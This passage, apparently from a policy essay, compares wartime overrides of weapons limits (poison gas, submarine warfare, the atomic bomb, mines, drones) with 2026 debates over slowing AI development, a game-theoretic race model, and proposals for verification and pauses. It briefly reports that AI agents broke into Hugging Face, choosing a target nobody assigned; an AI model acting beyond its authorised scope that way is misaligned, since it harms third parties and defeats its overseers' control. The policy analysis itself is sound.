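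These companies were reacting to peacetime competition, some of it for customers, and not to a threat of defeat in war. All the stated reasons come from the companies themselves, which would rather cite China or reckless rivals than lost revenue.

Developers have also slowed down without waiting for rivals. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. One reason was that a model called Astra might have crossed a threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework. The other was that OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), Anthropic said on 30 November that it had paused the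 general release of new advanced models. These pauses weaken the claim, reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), that no single lab can realistically slow down alone. They do not show that a lab could sustain a long pause, or any pause during a war.

### What governments could order

The main American law for directing industry in a crisis is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. The president can require a company to accept an order needed for national defence and fill it before other customers' orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. A company that wilfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000, and its managers can be imprisoned for up to a year.

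The government could use these powers to give the military priority access to computing power. Whether it could make a company remove a model's safeguards is less clear. Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026 but did not, and no court has ruled on the question. Federal regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply. A developer could argue that a model without safeguards is a product it has never sold, and the government could respond that it wants the same software on different terms.

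The Defense Production Act can also support caution. In October 2023 Joe Biden issued an order that used the act's information-gathering powers to make developers report on the training and safety testing of their largest models. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Another section of the act gives companies some protection from antitrust law when they make agreements in the interests of national defence under government supervision. A president could in principle use it to let AI developers agree to slow down together.

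The Supreme Court has limited presidential power over industry even in wartime. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the court ruled 6–3 that he needed authority from Congress to do so. The original Defense Production Act included a power to seize property. Congress let that power lapse in 1953 but could restore it quickly if it thought a war required it.

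The government can also stop a model from reaching its users. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing unspecified security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Anthropic suspended both models entirely for several weeks to comply, Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar abilities. These restrictions came when the United States was not at war with a great power.

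China's written powers are broader than those of the United States. Its 2010 law on defence mobilisation obliges organisations and individuals to accept the requisition of civilian resources, with compensation, and its 2017 intelligence law requires them to support state intelligence work. Chinese companies also have much less chance of challenging the government in court. Outsiders do not know what plans Beijing has for its AI developers in a war. In either country, the legal power to requisition a laboratory does not show that officials know how to run one.

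### A model of a dangerous race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, use game theory to work out how careful two rival states would be. Each state starts with a capability x and chooses a level of safety s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is x − s. The state with the better performance is more likely to win, and by how much depends on how *decisive* the race is. When decisiveness is low, the state with the worse performance often wins by luck, but when it is extremely high, even the smallest lead determines the winner.

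Only the winner uses the technology. It works with probability s, in which case the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − η. Otherwise it causes a disaster and both states get 0. The parameter η (eta) is *enmity*, meaning how much a state minds losing to this rival. A state that adds safety therefore makes its own victory less dangerous but gives a possibly more careless rival a better chance of winning.

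Suppose the race is extremely decisive, η is 0.8, and both states know that their capabilities are 1.4 and 1.2. The leader's safety equals the capability gap divided by η, up to a maximum of 1, so it is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The laggard's safety is (1 − η) times that, or 0.05. Both then have a performance of 1.15, so the leader is only just ahead and would be overtaken if it added any safety. The laggard could win by cutting its own safety further, but its technology would then work less than 5 percent of the time, for an expected payoff below 0.05. If it lets the leader win, it expects 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, so it has no reason to cut. The leader therefore wins, with a 75 percent chance of disaster.

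If enmity were only 0.4, the leader's safety would rise to 0.5 and the chance of disaster would fall to 50 percent. A crisis over Taiwan would presumably raise enmity, so it could make the race more dangerous even if the technology didn't change.

Secrecy can change the result in either direction. Suppose each state knows its own capability, x, but knows only that its rival's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. In an extremely decisive race, each state's safety is then x / (1 + η), up to a maximum of 1.

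| Capabilities | Chance of disaster if both are known | Chance of disaster if both are secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 and 1.2 | 75% | 22% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0% | 50% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 35% | 27% |

States that discover they are close rivals cut safety to stay ahead, while a state that discovers it is far ahead can be more careful. In this example, the first effect is larger on average when the race is extremely decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect outweighs the first as the race becomes less decisive, and openness then makes disaster less likely. They cite South Africa as a case in which secrecy prevented a race. It built six nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals did not rush to match a programme whose progress they could not see.

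Risk also rises if the losing state's tests can cause a disaster. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so it takes less care. This version is closer to AI development, because a laboratory that comes second can still lose control of a model.

Safety work does take resources. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitored. But the two-state model treats all safety as lost performance, while some safety work makes AI more useful, because militaries need weapons that follow instructions. The model also includes only two states, which choose once and cannot make agreements. Nobody knows the true values of its parameters, so its percentages only illustrate how the argument works.

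The result also depends on η. At η = 0.8, losing the race is four fifths as bad as the disaster, which may be plausible if the disaster is a serious accident but not if it is human extinction. η would be much smaller for a government that shared Arthur Compton's view that Nazi rule would be better than risking human extinction. At η = 0.1, a leader with a gap of 0.2 would choose maximum safety. In the model, then, the most dangerous governments are those that consider defeat nearly as bad as the disaster.

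### Proposals to slow development

In late July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes their explanation that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

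In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what badly aligned agents could do. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on common limits, and that democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another.

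The White House responded with a voluntary accord later that month. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve later models. Amodei still rejects a full pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

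Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports much of this but thinks it too weak. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He believes that making advanced AI safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with Beijing. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei responds to worries about China by arguing that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China by other means, such as chip controls.

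David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules for its own benefit (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). He had argued in September that product liability, rather than a system of official approvals, should discipline AI companies (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). On this view, a company that fears paying for the harm it causes will be careful even if it doesn't need a regulator's permission. He also told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

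Sacks has a point about regulatory capture, since a company as large as Anthropic can afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up can. But Amodei also opposes weakening liability and wants states to be able to pass stricter laws, which would be odd positions for a company seeking protection. Liability alone is a poor safeguard against the largest risks, because no company could pay the damages from a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

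### If war over Taiwan seemed near

Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced computer chips, so a war there would threaten the supply on which new AI models depend. The American and Chinese governments would probably try to get more from the chips they already had, and American officials could use the Defense Production Act to help decide who had access to them.

In their letter, the employees ask for tools that do not yet exist. Governments could still use these tools in a crisis if engineers and diplomats had already built them, but an American president would be unlikely to begin a joint project with China while preparing to fight it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) warns that unless people work out the mechanisms now, policymakers will resort to a flawed version later. A war scare would leave even less time to design a good one.

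Amodei's waiting period would restrict using a new model to build its successors, so the government could still use that model to defend its networks during a crisis. But officials who expected war in six months might object to a two-month delay in AI research, and Congress could suspend the law. Amodei's own reason for rejecting a pause, the need to stay ahead of authoritarian states, would be the obvious argument for suspending it. Even Lifland would resume development if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, though as slowly as possible "without losing to China".

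The power to block models would carry a different danger, because the government would be both the regulator and a customer with urgent needs. It might approve a risky model because the military wanted it, or threaten to block a safe one until the company accepted military terms. Amodei's plan calls for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. The dispute over Anthropic's supply-chain designation suggests that an administration may skip steps in such a process, and that courts disagree about how far to defer to the administration.

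Sacks's alternative might weaken the most, because the Defense Production Act protects companies from liability for harm that results from obeying an order under the act. If the government ordered a company to supply an AI system quickly, the company would have much less reason to fear lawsuits over that system. The voluntary accord would be even easier to abandon, since a company can leave it without breaking any law.

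### Terms that might last through a crisis

Copies of software are easy to hide, but training an advanced model needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check such training in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would check whether the fingerprints on a sample of chips matched that record. This could reveal a forbidden run without making the developer hand over the model. The method would fail if a country had a large stock of chips that inspectors did not know about, and it would catch less as developers learned to train dangerous models with fewer chips.

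Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying promises to slow down. They might work well inside American companies, even in wartime, if enough of them had security clearances. But neither China nor the United States would admit the other's evaluators to a military laboratory during a crisis. In the race model, if the two countries were close, telling each exactly how capable the other was could also make both cut back on safety. An agreement might therefore have inspectors verify that each side was respecting a limit without disclosing how well its AI systems performed.

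A government may be more willing to accept a limit that it can suspend in an emergency, but the suspension must end. Expiry dates have a poor record in American law. Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act more than 50 times, and presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades. A better rule might require a new vote every few months and restore the limit automatically if the vote fails. It would also have to cover models built during the suspension, because a model trained without safeguards will still exist after the emergency. For example, it could require developers to retest such a model before using it for anything else.

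Crisis contacts are the least demanding of these measures. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. If runaway AI agents attacked Chinese computers during a standoff over Taiwan, Beijing might mistake the attack for the start of a war. Such an attack is possible, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face chose a target nobody had told them to attack. Washington would want a way to explain, and Beijing would want to hear the explanation even if it had little trust in it. But a hotline only helps if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

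Reciprocal limits can reduce the problem of time inconsistency if neither side has to make its whole concession at once. The two governments could agree to keep their largest training runs below a certain size for a month at a time, and renew the agreement only if inspectors find no violation. Cheating would then always risk ending the rival's restraint. This works only if inspectors discover cheating quickly. It also fails if a one-month lead is enough to win the race, because the cheated side would have no chance to respond.

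The main objection is that a state facing defeat would ignore all of these terms. This is probably right for a state that expected to be conquered within weeks and believed that an unsafe AI system would save it, because no inspection regime could impose a penalty for cheating worse than being destroyed.

A war over Taiwan might not put either great power in that position. Taiwan could lose its independence, but the United States would not face conquest, and China's leaders would be more likely to fear for their hold on power than for their country's survival, unless the war became nuclear. The objection also depends on what the rule restricts. A commander could use an existing model within hours, so limits on using models would come under pressure at once. Training a new one takes months, so a government that abandoned safety rules on the first day of fighting might not get the new model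 until the war had been decided. In June 1942 German leaders gave up on an atomic bomb partly because it might have come too late. The faster AI can build its own successors, the less this delay protects limits on training, which is an argument for keeping Amodei's waiting period in force during a war.

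## What the cases share and where they differ

The table sets eight decisions against the six questions used to compare them.

| Case | Recorded fear or promise | Acute threat | Was it real? | Who decided | Alternatives | Restraint afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas, Germany 1915 | Hague limits on gas and poison | Losing a long war of attrition | Stalemate was real, destruction not near | The army | Ordinary shells and attacks | Nearly full reversal by 1997, with later breaches |
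| Submarines, United States 1941 | Treaty rule on safety of crews | War with Japan | Yes, though conquest was unlikely | Admiral Stark, perhaps without civilian approval | Surface blockade, with too few ships | Rule survives on paper, untested |
| Atomic bomb, 1939–45 | Civilian deaths, arms race, burning the atmosphere | A German bomb | Plausible at first, false after mid-1942 | Roosevelt, then Truman, with few advisers | Stopping in 1944, or a demonstration | Partial: no use since 1945, but about 12,200 warheads |
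| Perimeter, Soviet Union | Accidental nuclear war | A strike killing the leadership | The missiles were real, the intention doubtful | General Staff | Advance authority for senior officers | Crew apparently kept the last decision |
| Mines, five states 2025 | Decades of civilian casualties | Russian invasion | Unknown | Governments and parliaments | Other obstacles and weapons | Open-ended withdrawal |
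| Drones, Ukraine | Rule requiring human approval | Conquest by Russia | Yes | Companies, officers, defence ministry | Skilled pilots, or more drones per target | Rule remains, with unclear scope |
| Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026 | Supplier's ban on two uses | None that threatened defeat | – | Defence secretary | Other companies' models | Supplier kept its limits and lost the customer |
| AI developers' promises | Misuse and loss of control | Rivals getting ahead | Rivals are real, no war yet | Executives and boards | Joint limits | Some promises dropped, some short pauses |

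Restraint held in two cases where the people who had doubts also had power over the decision. The Soviet General Staff had that power over the automatic trigger, and Churchill's planners had it over the use of poison gas in 1944. Szilard and Franck had doubts about using the atomic bomb but no such power. Having power did not always lead to restraint, however, since the parliaments that left the mine ban could have kept it.

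### Nearness of defeat

Desperation is the obvious explanation for why countries override their caution in wartime. It fits both Ukraine and Britain in 1940. When invasion seemed close, Britain planned to gas German troops on its beaches, but by the autumn it had returned to a policy of using gas only in retaliation.

Germany in the spring of 1945 fits the explanation worst. The regime was about to be destroyed but still did not use its gas against the Allied armies. A possible reason, based on the inequality, is that Germany had little to gain if gas would have cut the chance of defeat only from 0.99 to 0.98. This can't be the whole answer, since the regime went on doing other destructive things that could not save it. The explanation also fits American submarines poorly, because the Navy planned to break the rule while the United States was still at peace.

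Statistical studies can test the effect of desperation across many more wars. *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (Downes 2006) examines interstate wars from 1816 to 2003 to find out when governments attack civilians. *Tallying Collateral Damage* (2009), a Duck of Minerva blog post about the data, counts 100 wars, with low, medium and high estimates of civilian deaths and a separate yes-or-no entry for whether a government targeted civilians directly.

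Downes found two main reasons why states attack civilians. In long wars of attrition, they grow desperate to win and to save their own soldiers' lives. In wars of conquest, they want to remove people who might later rebel. In *Targeting Civilians in War and Killing Civilians*, a review of Downes's later book, Kinsella (2008) adds that desperation affected democracies and dictatorships alike. According to the book, governments tended to describe the enemy as barbarous once a war had become severe, so the description was more a result of escalation than a cause.

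The political scientists Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco reached a similar conclusion in 2006 by a different method. They used regression to explain how many civilians each side killed on purpose in every interstate war from 1900 to 2003. States killed significantly more civilians in wars of attrition, wars against guerrillas, long wars and wars with expansive aims. Signing the Hague or Geneva conventions made no detectable difference, even when both sides had joined.

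Valentino, Huth and Croco found no evidence that a state's type of government affected how many civilians it intentionally killed. But Downes, in *Restraint or Propellant?*, found democracies significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 civilians. Because Downes's result is based on whether deaths passed a threshold rather than on their number, a few very large bombing campaigns or blockades could account for much of the difference between the findings.

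Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, gives desperation a smaller role. He studied interstate wars from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. For each pair of enemies, he graded how each side treated the other on nine subjects, including gas, prisoners, civilians and conduct at sea. The grades combine the severity of violations with their frequency. Of 947 cases with usable evidence, 41 percent showed full compliance, 32 percent high compliance, 21 percent low compliance and 6 percent little or none.

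In Morrow's data, states that lost a war complied less, but this effect was smaller than that of what the rule covered or how the enemy behaved. The timing of first violations is also evidence against desperation as an explanation. The daily risk that a side would commit its first violation was highest on the first day of a war, then fell by more than a third within ten days and to about an eighth of its starting level within a year.

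Only nine serious first violations came after a war had lasted a year, and in five of them neither side was clearly ahead. Serbia was the side most clearly losing in the nine cases. As its army fled across the Albanian mountains in 1915, it forced about 40,000 Austro-Hungarian prisoners to march with it, and many died. Morrow thinks Iraq's use of mustard gas against Iran in 1983 comes closest to a violation meant to prevent defeat, but the fighting was still near the border and Iraq was not about to lose.

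Part of this disagreement comes from what each study counts. Morrow dates the first violation, however minor, so a few soldiers who shoot prisoners in the first week can set the date for a whole war. Downes asks whether a government attacked civilians as a policy, which may take years of stalemate. The risk may also fall partly because the states most inclined to break a rule do so early, so those still complying after a year are a more law-abiding group. Among the cases here, the gas attack at Ypres, almost nine months into a deadlocked war, seems to fit Downes's account of desperation, while the American submarine order came on the first day of war, as Morrow's results would suggest.

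A sudden shock can also loosen rules within hours, as it did in Israel. The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 killed close to 1,200 people, and around 240 were taken hostage (Hathaway, 2024, *War Unbound*). The New York Times reported in December 2024, from military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, that Israel's army issued new targeting rules by early afternoon on the day of the attack. Mid-ranking officers could now approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians each, even when the targets were ordinary fighters. In earlier Gaza wars the limit had rarely reached ten. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, had reported in April 2024 that a program called Lavender marked men as suspected militants. Some of its six unnamed intelligence sources said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack. The army acknowledged that its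 rules had changed, but said that the war was unprecedented and that its methods followed the law. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, denied using AI to identify militants, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. If the reports are right, people still approved every strike, but the army let them accept more civilian deaths, and some had almost no time to refuse. The army reportedly tightened some limits from November 2023, though not to the earlier level. By March 2024 the campaign had killed more than 30,000 people in Gaza, and it is not known how many of them would have survived under the old rules.

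### An overestimated rival

Belfield's argument that states race against rivals who are not racing fits the later years of the Manhattan Project and the missile gap. It fits the American submarine campaign worst, because Stark's planners did not imagine a Japanese lead in submarines and were right that Japan depended on imports.

A government can also overestimate an enemy and still show restraint. In 1944, Britain overrated the V-2 but did not use gas. Some rivals have been as dangerous as people thought, including the Soviet Union in 1950 and Russia today.

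Mistaken estimates seem to explain the scale and persistence of a programme better than the decision to start one. Historians know from captured laboratories and papers that Germany had given up on a bomb. The explanation is harder to test for the mine withdrawals and the competition in AI, because the records that would show whether the fear was exaggerated are in Moscow and Beijing and may stay closed for decades.

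### Plans made beforehand

Several of these decisions had begun before the crisis that seemed to explain them, most clearly the American submarine order.

Morrow's results support this to some extent. He looked for serious violations that came much earlier than his statistical model predicted and found 17, including the American submarine campaign. In at least 11 of them, breaking the rule favoured the violator even if the victim answered in kind. A state that sees such an advantage in peacetime has good reason to use it as soon as war begins. The submarine campaign is unusual among these cases because American supply ships in the Pacific were also vulnerable, but Japan didn't send its submarines after them.

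The atomic bomb fits this explanation worst. In 1939 no government had a plan for one, and no armed service was asking for it. Britain also had no gas weapon ready before Ypres. Some plans were never carried out. Britain spent much of the Second World War ready to spray mustard gas from aircraft but never did so in battle.

Military staffs plan for many wars that never happen, and historians are more likely to search for the plan behind a famous decision than for the hundreds that nobody carried out, so plans look more predictive than they are. Preparation has a clearer effect on speed. Stark could act within hours of Pearl Harbor, while Finland needs years to replace the mines it destroyed. Legro's explanation, that armed services break the limits on weapons they believe win wars, may account for which plans they write.

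### Fear of retaliation

Morrow's strongest evidence concerns retaliation. He compared the grades of both sides in 1,066 cases. The grades matched more than half the time and were within one level of each other in over 90 percent of cases. If both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, each responded between 28 and 162 percent more strongly to the other's conduct, depending on the comparison. Ratification by both sides also made full compliance somewhat more likely. Once one side had broken a rule, there was almost a five-in-six chance that the other would break it within five days.

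Britain took five months to retaliate for the gas attack at Ypres, but Morrow's average includes violations that any soldier with a rifle can commit. He also points out that his data cannot show how often fear of retaliation prevented a violation, because two sides that both obey the rules may fear each other or may think violations are wrong.

*Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's 2014 book, illustrates the argument with German prison camps in the Second World War. About 4 percent of prisoners from the Western powers died there, compared with 57 percent of Soviet prisoners. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the treaties on prisoners, and the Soviet Union had not. But the example is weaker than it looks, because Nazi racial policy would have led to much the same difference even if the Soviet Union had ratified them. Chilton also finds it hard to follow exactly how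 Morrow tested each hypothesis.

States followed the rules on chemical and biological weapons best and those on civilians worst. Morrow attributes this to how much individuals can do without orders. Any soldier can kill a civilian, but nobody can use gas unless commanders hand it out. When undisciplined soldiers break the rules, the enemy cannot tell whether their government intended it, and retaliation spreads.

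Conduct at sea came third best of the eight subjects Morrow ranked, which clashes with the record of both world wars. This is probably mainly because he counts pairs of enemies, so a small war in which neither navy did much counts as much as the Pacific campaign. Central control can also either enforce a restraint or remove it. Admirals could have enforced the submarine rule on their captains, but Stark abolished it for the whole American fleet with one order. A ministry that controls the software on its drones would have the same kind of power to enforce or drop a requirement for human approval.

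The study also helps explain why gas was not used in a war in which both sides burned cities. Morrow tested whether enemies respond to one kind of violation with another, such as killing civilians because the other side has mistreated prisoners. Of 28 comparisons, one was statistically significant at the 5 percent level, about what chance alone would produce. But he found that states that broke the rules on bombing tended to break those on gas and submarines too. Britain and the United States did not follow that pattern in the Second World War.

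Ukraine's drones fit the retaliation argument worst. Russia can respond in kind, but this has made both armies hurry rather than hold back. Ukraine adopted its rule on human approval unilaterally, and Russia has made no matching promise that it could withdraw if Ukraine broke the rule.

Studies of interstate wars leave out many victims who had no means of retaliating. MacDonald (2023), in *Civilized Barbarism*, collected 193 cases of colonial war between 1816 and 2003. Three quarters of the states fighting them targeted civilians, compared with less than a third in interstate wars. He found more attacks on civilians where the colonised people fought as guerrillas, where the colonial power saw them as a different race, and where it relied on settlers or local intermediaries. His explanation rests mainly on these factors rather than on retaliation. Still, estimates based only on wars between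 recognised states overstate how strong the laws of war were for much of the world.

### Counting and inspection

Weapons that inspectors can count should be easier to give up, because each side can see whether the other has done so. The destruction of declared chemical weapons and the cuts in nuclear arsenals fit this pattern. Mines fit it worst, since they are easy to count and five countries left the ban anyway. The limit on gas between 1939 and 1945 also fits poorly, because it mostly held in Europe without inspections. Inspection seems to matter more for keeping both sides compliant after they have given up a weapon than for restraining them when they are afraid.

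The United States gave up biological weapons when it was under little pressure to keep them. On 25 November 1969 Richard Nixon announced that the country would renounce them and limit its research to defence, and by 1973 it had destroyed its stocks. His advisers doubted that germs would be much use in battle, and nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, then banned the weapons internationally but set up no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it while building a secret programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the truth was admitted only in 1992, by the Russian president Boris Yeltsin. Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the programme who moved to the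 United States, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The American renunciation was real, but it did not persuade the Soviet Union, partly because the Soviets had no way to check it. The United States still did not go back to making biological weapons, because it thought it could do without them. A government is less likely to think that about a weapon its generals expect to decide a war.

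### What the public would accept

Leaders who break a rule may have to answer to voters, but voters can change their minds during a war, as some Americans did about poison gas by 1945. Survey experiments study such shifts by giving randomly chosen groups slightly different versions of a story, so any difference in their answers must come from the wording or chance.

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino adapted the choice Truman faced in 1945. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* describes how the polling company YouGov asked Americans to imagine that a ground war in Iran had stalled after killing 10,000 American soldiers. The president could press on to Tehran and lose another 20,000, or attack the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. One group read that a nuclear strike would kill 100,000 civilians, another that it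 would kill two million, and a third that ordinary bombs would kill 100,000.

Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* reports that almost half of those offered the strike that would kill two million people preferred it to the invasion. Fifty-nine percent said they would approve if the president had already ordered it. A president who expects approval afterwards does not need majority support beforehand. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that public support for sparing civilians was "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war".

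Saving soldiers was not the only motive. In a version that offered a negotiated end to the war, more than 40 percent of participants still chose to kill 100,000 Iranians rather than let Ali Khamenei remain as a spiritual leader. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* takes this as a sign that they wanted vengeance.

When Charli Carpenter and Alex Montgomery later repeated the experiment with a different question format, support dropped sharply, especially when people first had to think about the ethics or legality of targeting civilians. More than 80 percent agreed that civilians should never be the object of an attack, UMass Amherst reported.

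*US public opinion could tie Trump's hands in war with Iran* (Carpenter, 2025) describes a further survey from July 2024, in which a majority opposed a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. About half of respondents with military training said they would obey an order to take part in such a strike, and over a third said they would refuse. When Carpenter's group asked again in June 2025, just before the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, the share who said they would obey had fallen by five percentage points.

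The two sets of results are compatible, because a person can sincerely support a rule and still approve of breaking it when a survey describes thousands of dying soldiers. A government does something similar when it overrides its long-term caution. In a real war, people would face both kinds of prompt, as lawyers explained the rule and generals counted the casualties. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* describes later work by Sagan and Valentino that also found that attitudes shift with the arguments people encounter in the press.

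*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports online experiments, begun in 2019, that varied the same Iran scenario. It finds "no general human approach to nuclear weapons in war", because answers depended heavily on context and personal differences. It therefore warns against assuming that leaders in a deep crisis would avoid using nuclear weapons.

UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority* reports a survey that happened to coincide with the U.S. bombing of Iran in June 2025. During the bombing, the share of military-trained Americans who thought the president alone should control nuclear weapons fell by ten percentage points. The crisis made these people more cautious, the opposite of what the theory of overrides would suggest. But the United States had chosen to attack and few Americans were at risk, so the threat was not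 acute. Respondents might have answered differently if Iranian missiles had been hitting American cities.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, ran the most relevant experiments on them. Earlier polls had asked Americans about the weapons without any context, and most had been opposed. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Horowitz used two survey experiments to vary the circumstances. People became significantly more willing to develop the weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. The argument "if we don't, they will" swayed people who had no career or contract at stake. But Horowitz asked about *developing* the weapons, and someone may want their country to have a weapon without wanting to use it first.

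None of this shows that public opinion decided the historical cases. Governments kept the atomic bomb, the submarine plans and Perimeter secret. The votes on mines came closest to a public choice. In the other cases, surveys can at most suggest whether leaders would have suffered politically for what they did.

### What the evidence cannot settle

Eight cases are too few to distinguish between five explanations. If each explanation is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, most of which have no example here. The cases also influenced one another, so counting them as eight independent tests would exaggerate the evidence. Britain used gas because Germany had, four of the five countries leaving the mine ban announced their recommendation together, and AI developers cite each other's behaviour.

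The list also underrepresents states that showed restraint. Sweden lay close to the Soviet Union, belonged to no alliance and studied building an atomic bomb for years after 1945, but it gave up the option and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. If the list included Sweden and other frightened states that considered a bomb and stopped, overrides would look less automatic.

The statistical studies avoid some of this by including wars in which states obeyed the rules. But states choose which treaties to join, and a government that already intends to treat prisoners well has less reason to refuse a treaty on prisoners. Ratification may therefore be correlated with good behaviour without causing it. The studies also begin when the fighting starts, so they miss decisions governments made in peacetime, such as building Perimeter or leaving the mine ban.

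A larger gap separates these studies from the question of long-term caution. When a soldier shoots a prisoner, the harm is immediate and falls on the enemy. The people who worried about the atomic bomb or self-guiding drones feared a harm that would come later and might fall on everyone, including their own side. Morrow's data can show how often states break rules that protect their enemies, but not how much weight a frightened government gives to a danger it is creating for itself.
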